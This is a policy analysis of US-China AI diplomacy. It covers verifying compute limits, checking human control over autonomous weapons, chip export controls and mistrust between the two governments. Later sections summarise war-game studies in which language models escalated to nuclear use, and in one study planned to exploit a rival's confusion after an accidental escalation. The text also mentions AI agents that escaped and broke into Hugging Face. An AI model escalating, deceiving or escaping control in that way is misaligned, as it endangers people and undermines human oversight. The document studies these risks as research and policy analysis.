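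Very large training runs are the easiest thing to check. The two countries could, for example, agree to declare every run of more than 10²⁷ calculations. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a run of that size would take 100,000 chips about 116 days (10⁷ seconds). At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 150 megawatts, more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the transformers and cooling equipment at such a site, and the chip purchases could also be traced.

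The developer could divide the work among ten sites of 15 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary data centres. The sites would have to exchange a great deal of data, which would slow training but not necessarily prevent it. Inspectors cannot distinguish training from ordinary use by satellite, so they would also need some access to the computers.

In one possible method, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. The inspectors later pick some stretches of training at random and repeat them to see whether each saved copy leads to the next. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches and the inspectors repeat 60, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the run is divided into 10,000 stretches, repeating 60 takes only 0.6% of the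 original computing. But if the developer has falsified only 0.1% of the stretches, inspectors who repeat 60 have about a 6% chance of finding a false one.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than computing power to checking a training run by repeating part of it. The checker needs the model, the data and the training program, the things a leading company least wants a rival to see. The two countries could build a shared facility that checks the work and reports only whether it matches, but each would have to be sure that the other had not put a backdoor in the equipment.

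Rivals have solved similar problems before. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for checking nuclear agreements. Another example is the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft for unauthorized sensors before the flight or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. An AI inspection could copy this by letting the host provide the machines and the visitor examine them. The treaty also shows that countries can abandon such arrangements, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed.

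The largest gap is undeclared chips. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 90% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the whole run in the example. Counting China's chips to within 10% would be difficult because restricted American chips are traded secretly and Huawei is producing more of its own. The United States would also have to open its data centres to inspectors, and American companies own far more chips than anyone in China.

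A limit would also need regular revision. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model each year, then after three years a run just below the limit would produce a model that once took eight times as much computing. And a limit on large runs would hardly affect most of what the PLA is buying. A contractor can adapt a free DeepSeek model to sort sonar recordings with a few chips, and satellites would not detect the work.

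### Checking that a person decides

A promise of human control over weapons leaves none of these traces. Besides the difficulty of telling civilian AI from military AI, Kahl points out that an observer can hardly tell which military drones or satellites contain AI. He adds that the openness needed to check an agreement could expose weaknesses or help spies.

An inspector could visit a base, watch an operator approve and refuse a drone's targets, and leave satisfied that the drone needs approval for each one. That night, a technician could change one setting so that it no longer does, without altering the drone's shape, radio or engine. Breaking a limit on AI training would take months of computing in a large building, but changing this setting takes minutes and can wait until the first day of a war.

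Digital fingerprints would also help a little. A military could record a fingerprint of a drone's software and let inspectors confirm later that it had not changed, without showing them the code. The check would cover only that drone at that moment. A PLA brigade with thousands of drones could keep the approved version installed in peacetime and an unapproved one on a disk, and American forces could do the same.

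Hardware would be somewhat harder to change. A designer could build a drone whose warhead stays locked until it receives a coded signal from an operator, much as a permissive action link locks a nuclear weapon. But jamming the signal would keep the warhead locked. Inspectors would also have to take weapons apart to confirm that the lock was real, and an engineer could replace a part after they left.

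Even if the software is unaltered, the operator may have no real control. Sun wrote in the earlier Brookings text that the human role is often only "formal approval or symbolic oversight", and that governments should have to demonstrate control instead of asserting it. Records of past decisions could partly demonstrate it. An operator who spent 40 seconds on a typical target and refused one in ten was probably judging them, while one who approved 2,000 in a row at two seconds each was not. But neither military is likely to hand over these records, because they would reveal how well its sensors work and what it is willing to hit, and a dishonest government could invent them.

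Kahl's more modest suggestions avoid this difficulty. The two militaries could exchange their principles for testing AI and documents about the process, without sharing code. They could also announce drone swarm exercises in advance and share safety lessons afterwards. A foreign observer at such an exercise might see an operator call a swarm back, which would show that the PLA can do it and has trained people to try, but not that a commander would keep the link open in a battle over Taiwan.

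Two governments may keep a promise that nobody can check if neither gains much by breaking it. Washington, for example, would gain little by staying silent about a runaway AI agent in a Chinese hospital. But a secret stock of drones that choose their own targets would give either government a real advantage, and with current methods the other would learn of it only when the drones attacked.

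## Export controls, mistrust and domestic politics as obstacles

Promises that nobody can check depend on some trust, and American chip policy strains that trust. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI safety talks for Washington, was also one of the main officials pushing for the rule.

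### What China can still buy and rent

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, has given a military reason for them since 2022. It wanted to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In October 2023 it barred exporters from shipping advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether the ban covered renting out the chips.

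Many companies assumed that the 2023 US export controls on advanced AI chips did not cover renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that the 2023 wording covered renting all along.

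| Route to American computing power | Position since November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's most advanced chips | Closed |
| Buying the H200, an older Nvidia chip | Requires a licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Renting chips in another country | The data centre or its supplier needs a licence above a set amount of computing power |
| Buying through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Shipments there require a licence, with an exemption for US-headquartered recipients |

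The renting threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is so low that 750 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would need about 42 years to finish a training run of 10²⁷ calculations. The rule therefore affects much ordinary commercial computing as well as the training of the most advanced models. A Chinese company could stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several unrelated data centres, but BIS adds the sites together if they share resources and workloads.

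The controls are in some ways looser on buying chips than on renting them. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. A Malaysian data centre, by contrast, now needs a licence to rent Tencent 800 of these chips.

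Approvals do not guarantee sales, however. Bessent told CNBC there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China, The Straits Times reported, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chip there.

The new rule may not survive in its present form, because a court might decide that BIS lacks the authority to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and that the agency had urged Congress to give it the power to regulate remote access. Congress has not passed a law doing so.

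### How much the controls slow the PLA

McFaul and Bresnick base their military argument for export controls mainly on the fact that the PLA adapts commercial models. If companies such as DeepSeek have fewer chips, their models should be weaker, and so should the military software that contractors build from them.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting abroad and another 7% from smuggling. If enforcement removed both sources, Chinese companies would have about 60% of the computing power they would otherwise have had. If better methods halve the computing power a given model needs each year, the companies would make up the difference in about nine months (log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.74 years). The real delay could be shorter, because some renting will remain legal and Huawei may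 make more chips, or longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

A nine-month lead matters less against a military that adopts new models slowly and can do much of its work with existing ones than it does in a close race between companies. The strongest argument for the controls is that several restrictions together could keep China's best models, and therefore the PLA's, behind for years.

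Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues against export controls on the grounds that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls. But Beijing already protects Huawei to some extent. McFaul and Bresnick report that it has issued guidance to limit Chinese laboratories' use of foreign chips. It might well have done so regardless of which exports Washington allowed.

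### Whether the controls show hostile intent

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Beijing sees the military explanation as a pretext for keeping China behind.

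The text of the rule partly supports this. It exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. A Chinese hospital company training a model to read X-rays would get no exemption. Bessent and Trump also want American companies to keep their lead. Washington plainly wants to slow Chinese AI in general, not only the PLA's.

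The American reply is that civilian and military AI cannot be cleanly separated. Under military-civil fusion, the PLA can adapt almost any good Chinese model, so exempting civilian AI from controls would also exempt much military AI. On this view, broad controls need not be intended to ruin China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, told an audience in December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", but that it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026). A Chinese planner could believe him and still conclude that Washington means to keep China weaker.

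### Talks and controls at the same time

Bessent maintains that rivalry over AI need not affect agreements on its dangers, and some evidence supports this. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and less than a month later, in California, Xi agreed to talks on AI. The controls of November 2026 did not stop the Shenzhen summit either. In its account of that meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

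But Beijing does sometimes retaliate for chip controls. In December 2024, weeks after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American restrictions. These minerals go into chips and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

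On 17 November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Beijing still extended the suspension that was due to expire ten days later, although letting it lapse would have been the easiest countermeasure. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, described this as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch".

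The next few months will test that separation. The extended truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to renew the truce before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

The dispute over chip restrictions may already have harmed the AI dialogue. Before the summit, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the November session. That session may not have taken place, but there is no public evidence that chips were the reason.

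Bessent's claim is most believable for measures that require neither side to give anything up, such as a warning about an escaped AI agent. Beijing has little reason to refuse such a warning over chip controls, but it has more reason to keep American inspectors out of its data centres while American officials are looking for smuggled chips.

### Spying, copying and cyberattacks

In November, the chip dispute became linked to an alleged spy case. Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese firms and is under US investigation over possible chip smuggling. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspect her of having spied for China. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and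 competition* (2026), and Huang has said he never believed it. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. On 1 December he told congressional investigators under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but that the company had obeyed the law.

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* shows that officials were already drafting such a rule months before the scandal. The scandal probably made the new rule easier to issue and harder to oppose.

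Mistrust harms safety talks by discouraging personal contact. A channel for reporting AI incidents would need American engineers to give Chinese counterparts details of a failure within hours. But a company whose staff could face questions in Congress about their Chinese acquaintances may prefer to leave all such contact to lawyers.

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. McFaul and Bresnick write that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories reportedly did this with American models. Export controls do little to prevent distillation because it doesn't require moving chips or files across a border. The suspicion gives American companies a reason to show outsiders less of how their models work, which makes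 it harder to compare safety tests.

Beijing can answer that Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, while the leading American models remain closed. This is a fair point about access, but publishing models does little to help incident reporting, because developers cannot track every copy.

Bessent also said that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the American lead is the best defence against them. But an attack that uses a Chinese model need not come from China, and Beijing can reply that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The two governments could exchange technical evidence about particular attacks through the incident channel, which would at least show whether each side takes the other's evidence seriously.

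Some arguments for dialogue make mistrust worse. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it also gives PLA officers a strong reason to say nothing. The PLA's AI purchasing notices have already gone offline, and if it hides its requests for software, it is unlikely to discuss how the software fails.

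### Who is in the room

Bessent has power over export controls, the subject Beijing cares about most, although the Treasury neither commands troops nor tests AI models. BIS's announcement described the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

This also makes Bessent an awkward partner on safety. Bessent is offering He Lifeng cooperation on AI accidents just after restricting China's access to AI chips. If Beijing thinks he would relax the controls in return for concessions, it may withhold cooperation on safety to get better terms. Bessent might likewise keep the chip controls in place to get more from Beijing. Officials who dealt only with accidents would be less able and less tempted to make this trade.

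The US government is also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed, then played down the disagreement after Shenzhen. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. The Commerce Department also houses the centre that tests advanced models, so a feud with the Treasury could keep the most knowledgeable Americans out of the talks.

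The two militaries meet separately, and their meetings have become more frequent. The Korea Times reports that Washington has been preparing for months for visits to China by Colby and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But progress on the memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. This disagreement is evidence against the common assumption that the PLA is always the reluctant party.

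The purges in China's high command make Chinese officers poor long-term partners in these talks. An American admiral cannot know whether a general he trusts will still be in his post next year. A Chinese officer who has seen his superiors purged also has good reason to report what the Americans said and volunteer nothing himself. The danger has not passed, as Beijing opened an investigation into a fourth Politburo member of the current term on 24 November.

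The purges also concentrate decisions in Xi's hands, and he wants calm relations with Washington before the Party's leadership congress in 2027. He could therefore order the PLA to accept a hotline or a rule more easily than a divided commission could agree to one. But using a hotline in a crisis would be difficult, because officers would need to act on their own judgement at short notice, and the purges have discouraged them from doing so.

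### Politics at home

Trump's position leaves his negotiators few options. He rejects "globalist" regulation of AI but also says that AI needs watching. These views are compatible with an incident channel, which would not regulate anyone, but hard to reconcile with any agreement that would require American companies to test their models or report accidents.

He is also much friendlier to chip sales than most of Congress. On the day of the November rule he said that selling China less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported. Congress is moving the other way, and in both parties. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, lists several routes:

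- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports. A House committee advanced it by 42 votes to 2 in January.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give the department clear authority over remote access.
- A proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China.

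Under the first of these, Congress could block a sale only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president could veto, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The amendment would matter more, because neither Bessent nor Trump could trade away a ban written into law. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have signalled that they want stricter controls, so Beijing can expect less from a bargain over chips the longer it waits.

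Beijing values the safety talks partly as a place to complain about chip export controls, so it might lose interest if a law fixed the controls in place and complaining could achieve nothing. In theory, such a law could also help the talks by removing chips as a subject of negotiation.

Congress could also strengthen the American side. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set a federal minimum for safeguards on powerful models. If such a law also required companies to report serious incidents to the government, American officials would have incident data to share through the channel.

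Chinese politics makes a cap on computing power much harder for Beijing to accept than a rule about accidents. In its statements on chips, Beijing defends its "development interests" alongside its sovereignty and security, and a cap would look at home like agreeing to stay behind. Setting the same cap for both countries might not help, since American companies already have far more chips.

China's demand for a leading UN role is less of an obstacle. Beijing joined the bilateral dialogue without giving up that demand, and in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that covered UN reform and reducing nuclear risks. The demand seems to be more about where general rules are written than about whether China will talk to Washington.

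### What diplomacy could change

Several of these obstacles come from habits and arrangements that the governments could change within months. They could add military officers and model testers to the dialogue, finish the accident memorandum and write down what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen. Washington could avoid announcing new controls in the week of a summit, or at least explain them to Beijing beforehand. None of these steps would require either country to give up weapons or chips. Georgetown researcher Sam Bresnick told VOA that the most realistic aim was to start by discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them within its own system.

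Other obstacles would remain even if the diplomats did everything well. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. As long as both are true, Washington has reason to protect its lead and Beijing has reason to reject limits that would preserve it. Trump also has only two years left in office, and his successor could inherit the talks without the personal warmth that he and Xi have relied on.

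Export controls conflict most sharply with verification. A limit on large training runs would depend on an honest count of each country's chips. Under the November rule, American suppliers that use the exemption for the five countries must file monthly reports on what they ship, in what quantities and to whom. These reports will provide some of the information needed, but only to Washington. A Chinese company with smuggled chips could not declare them without exposing its supplier, and American officials could use an honest Chinese declaration to shut down the supply. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to refuse a count as long as the United States is trying to keep these chips out of China.

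## Crisis simulations and the risks if cooperation fails

If these obstacles prevent any agreement on limits, both militaries will probably use AI in their next crisis. No such crisis has happened yet, so researchers have simulated one with human experts, language models, or both. In some simulations the models were more cautious than people, and in others they readily used nuclear weapons. Much of this difference comes from differences in the simulations' rules.

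### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Boats of China's maritime militia confront an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advised the US president and recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second round, the president had used the weapon whatever the team advised, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The team then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

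Three OpenAI models played the same game, each writing the whole discussion of a six-person team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

After a restrained first round, human teams turned to aggressive actions 65% of the time and GPT-4o did so 86% of the time. The margins of error just touch, so this difference is suggestive at best. It is clearer that the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, so a president who used such a model in place of a staff meeting would miss the debate that a meeting is meant to provide. Describing the advisers all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices.

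It is also worrying that the weapon's accuracy had no detectable effect on the human experts' choices, although 48 teams are too few to reveal a small effect. The players mostly represented an American perspective, and the models are now old.

### Eight invented countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations with no human players. In each simulation, one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model was run ten times in each of three scenarios: no prior conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

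Every model built up its military forces and escalated at first. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7%. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, which probably explains most of the gap.

Rivera and colleagues suspect that models learn to escalate from academic writing, which covers how countries escalate more than how they stop. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, has suggested that nuclear strategists may have a responsibility to write with AI models in mind. But the cause is still uncertain. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) answer "We Don't Know" and describe their own game between two nuclear states with AI players.

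Simple changes can make a model much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small Mistral model that had little safety training. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, and the model no longer launched nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature.

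A test of one model with ten runs per setting is too small to support that conclusion. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that conceded everything would score very well. An officer who wanted bold advice could ask the model for it just as easily.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

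At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario's story.

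The game also had an accident rule, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player intended. The rival saw only the result. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of this rule. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the rule turned them into a full strategic attack. After escalating by accident, some models planned to exploit their rival's confusion instead of trying to explain.

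The rules rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and also objects that the accident rule forced further escalation. Deadline games also had an end point known in advance, whereas a real government has to live with the consequences of its actions.

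### One model, two very different results

A newer test shows how much a simulation's results depend on its rules. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight American and Chinese models chose from fixed lists of answers. The models gave about 380,000 answers across versions of the scenarios that varied the wording and countries. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation.

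GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. The length of his games, about 16 turns on average, explains part of the difference. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest of the difference probably comes from the rewards, the deadlines and the rival's own escalation.

The models recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons much more often than using them. The share of answers that recommended either one ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both developers are Chinese, so a developer's nationality explains little. The country a model was advising mattered more, with an average of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of the gap between countries may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. In a smaller sample where China was deciding,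 a quarter of the answers cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. DeepSeek was the least consistent, at 25%, and for 42% of the questions it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A version of DeepSeek that a contractor adapted for the PLA might behave better or worse.

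Models can also give bad advice on cooperation. GLM and Google's Gemini recommended against arms control agreements in about 70% of their answers. But in a smaller test that allowed models to reject the listed options, all 14 rejections on arms control proposed cooperation with conditions. The yes-or-no question had left no room for that answer, which a diplomat would probably find most useful.

Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results cannot show whether people would be steadier or less inclined to threaten than the models.

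### People in command of AI-enabled forces

A few games have had people make the decisions instead. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of a Taiwan game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which an AI-enabled defensive system makes a crisis escalate out of control. The journalist played a Chinese general, alongside congressional staff and China experts in Washington. Such a game can show how Americans expect Chinese commanders to react, but not how the PLA would react.

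*Artificial Instinct*, from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, compares human and AI advisers in a simulated Taiwan Strait conflict. Contrary to the usual worry about AI, the humans repeatedly raised the stakes and signalled that they would confront China, while the AI's advice aimed to limit the confrontation. NSI still had concerns about the AI's reliability and called for more games. One game cannot show that AI is generally more careful, but this one is evidence against the claim that models always push towards war.

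### Why a game is weak evidence about a command post

A model's choices in a war game may differ from the advice it would give a general. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of how the language of a question changes a model's advice, presented the decision as an academic game, partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The PLA's software presumably works in Chinese, so tests in English may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

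A real command system would also have its own instructions, sensors and secret data, and a staff to question its advice. People behave differently in games too. A general in a real crisis would be right to challenge an unrealistic assumption, but the Hoover Institution (2023), in its player brief for a US-China game set in 2026, asked participants to respect the rules even when they seemed unrealistic.

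The experiments are more useful as evidence of how advice can go wrong. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five staff officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). That one answer is enough to make a commander who already favours a threat feel supported.

Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible also raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points. An exhausted commander is likely to describe the situation in those terms. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials overwhelmed by information may carry out a model's proposals with little thought.

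There is little public evidence of how often this happens in war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* raises concerns about human control over Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, but notes that the account comes from six unnamed intelligence officers and remains largely unverified. It argues for using realistic wargames with controlled variables to study such risks.

### How AI advice could speed up a war

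For AI advice to cause a war, several things would have to go wrong in sequence.

| Step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Both staffs ask software for options in a crisis | Good: both militaries are acquiring such software |
| The software recommends a forceful action | Mixed: results depend on the model, the question and the rules |
| A tired commander accepts it without much thought | Plausible, with little evidence from real command posts |
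| The other side mistakes a limited or accidental action for the start of an attack | Good that leaders misread each other, from past crises |
| Both sides keep escalating before their leaders can talk | Weak: no real case involving AI |

If the five steps have invented probabilities of 80%, 20%, 50%, 50% and 10%, the whole sequence has a 0.4% chance of happening in each crisis. Halving any one of these probabilities halves that chance. Either military could make forceful recommendations less likely without the other's cooperation, for example by using the prompts that Elbaum and Panter tested. Correcting a misreading requires the other government to answer the phone, so a failure of cooperation would do most of its harm in the last two steps.

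### A cyberattack blamed on the wrong government

If an escaped AI agent from the US or China damaged a network in the other country, that country's government might blame its rival's government and retaliate. The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence that an escaped agent could do such damage.

Whom the victim of an attack blames could depend on when it happens. Suppose an attack on China is four times as likely to be traced to an American data centre if Washington ordered it as if it did not. In a quiet month, Chinese officials might start with a 5% estimate that Washington was responsible, and tracing the attack to the data centre would raise it to about 17%. During a Taiwan crisis, they might start at 50%, and the same evidence would raise their estimate to 80%.

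Retaliation is the least plausible step in the scenario, because past cyber operations have rarely caused serious escalation. War games may also fail to test how players decide who is to blame. Nextgov's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* (2026) describes an exercise in July in which US lawmakers responded to AI-driven attacks on ports, railways and airports. The scenario specified that the hackers were Chinese, so the exercise seems to have tested defence more than attribution. An exercise in which a runaway American or Chinese agent carried out the attack would be more useful for designing an incident channel.

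### Testing cut short

A military that fears falling behind could shorten its tests, field software with an undiscovered fault and find the fault during a crisis. Formal race models and an experiment with human volunteers support the idea that this fear leads to shorter testing, but neither shows that the PLA or the Pentagon has cut a particular test because of it. Commanders also have a strong reason to test weapons, since faulty ones could kill their own troops.

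A shortened test can miss failures that are rare or that appear only under certain conditions. If a model gives a disastrous recommendation in 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 50 runs, their chance is about 39%. They also need to vary the conditions, because a tester who had tried GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have judged it fairly restrained.

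Restraint in nuclear matters is also only one of the things a test should cover. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* extends Rivera's method to legal risk and moral harm, since a model could avoid escalation and still recommend an unlawful attack. <br>

### Military AI in other hands

Without agreed limits, the United States and China might also do less to stop military AI from spreading to other states and armed groups. An armed group could then use it in a way that draws in a larger power. The spread is well documented. Models can be downloaded, and drones are advertised abroad as autonomous. Rivera and colleagues note that users can remove a model's safety training fairly easily, which makes the behaviour of GPT-4-Base more relevant than it first appears.

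But this danger depends less than the other three on whether Washington and Beijing cooperate. An agreement could restrict future exports of complete weapons, though it could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

### The case that failure would matter little

The agreements reached so far do not limit any weapon, so losing them would change little on the battlefield. Both militaries also have their own reasons to keep people in command. The Communist Party does not want software that escapes its control, and no American president is likely to give up the decision to start a war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. If governments already want human control, a treaty adds less than its supporters suppose. But keeping a person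 in command does not ensure that they get good advice.

Deterrence may also hold without agreements about AI, because each government would still know that a nuclear war could destroy it. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. This record is encouraging, but it is short enough that even if the risk were 3.7% a year, there would be a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without nuclear use. Payne adds that nobody can observe how the taboo on nuclear use would hold under pressures that have not yet occurred. Leaders in past crises had hours or days to think, and AI may leave future leaders less time.

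A hollow agreement could make both sides less safe. Suppose a government that detects 80% of dangerous AI incidents by itself joins a channel for sharing incident reports. Trusting its partner to report problems, it cuts its own monitoring until it detects only 50%. If the partner reports half of all incidents, regardless of whether the government has detected them, the government now learns of 75%, down from 80% before it joined. Had it kept its own monitoring unchanged, it would have learned of 90%. To get the full benefit of the channel, both governments must keep monitoring as carefully as they did without it.
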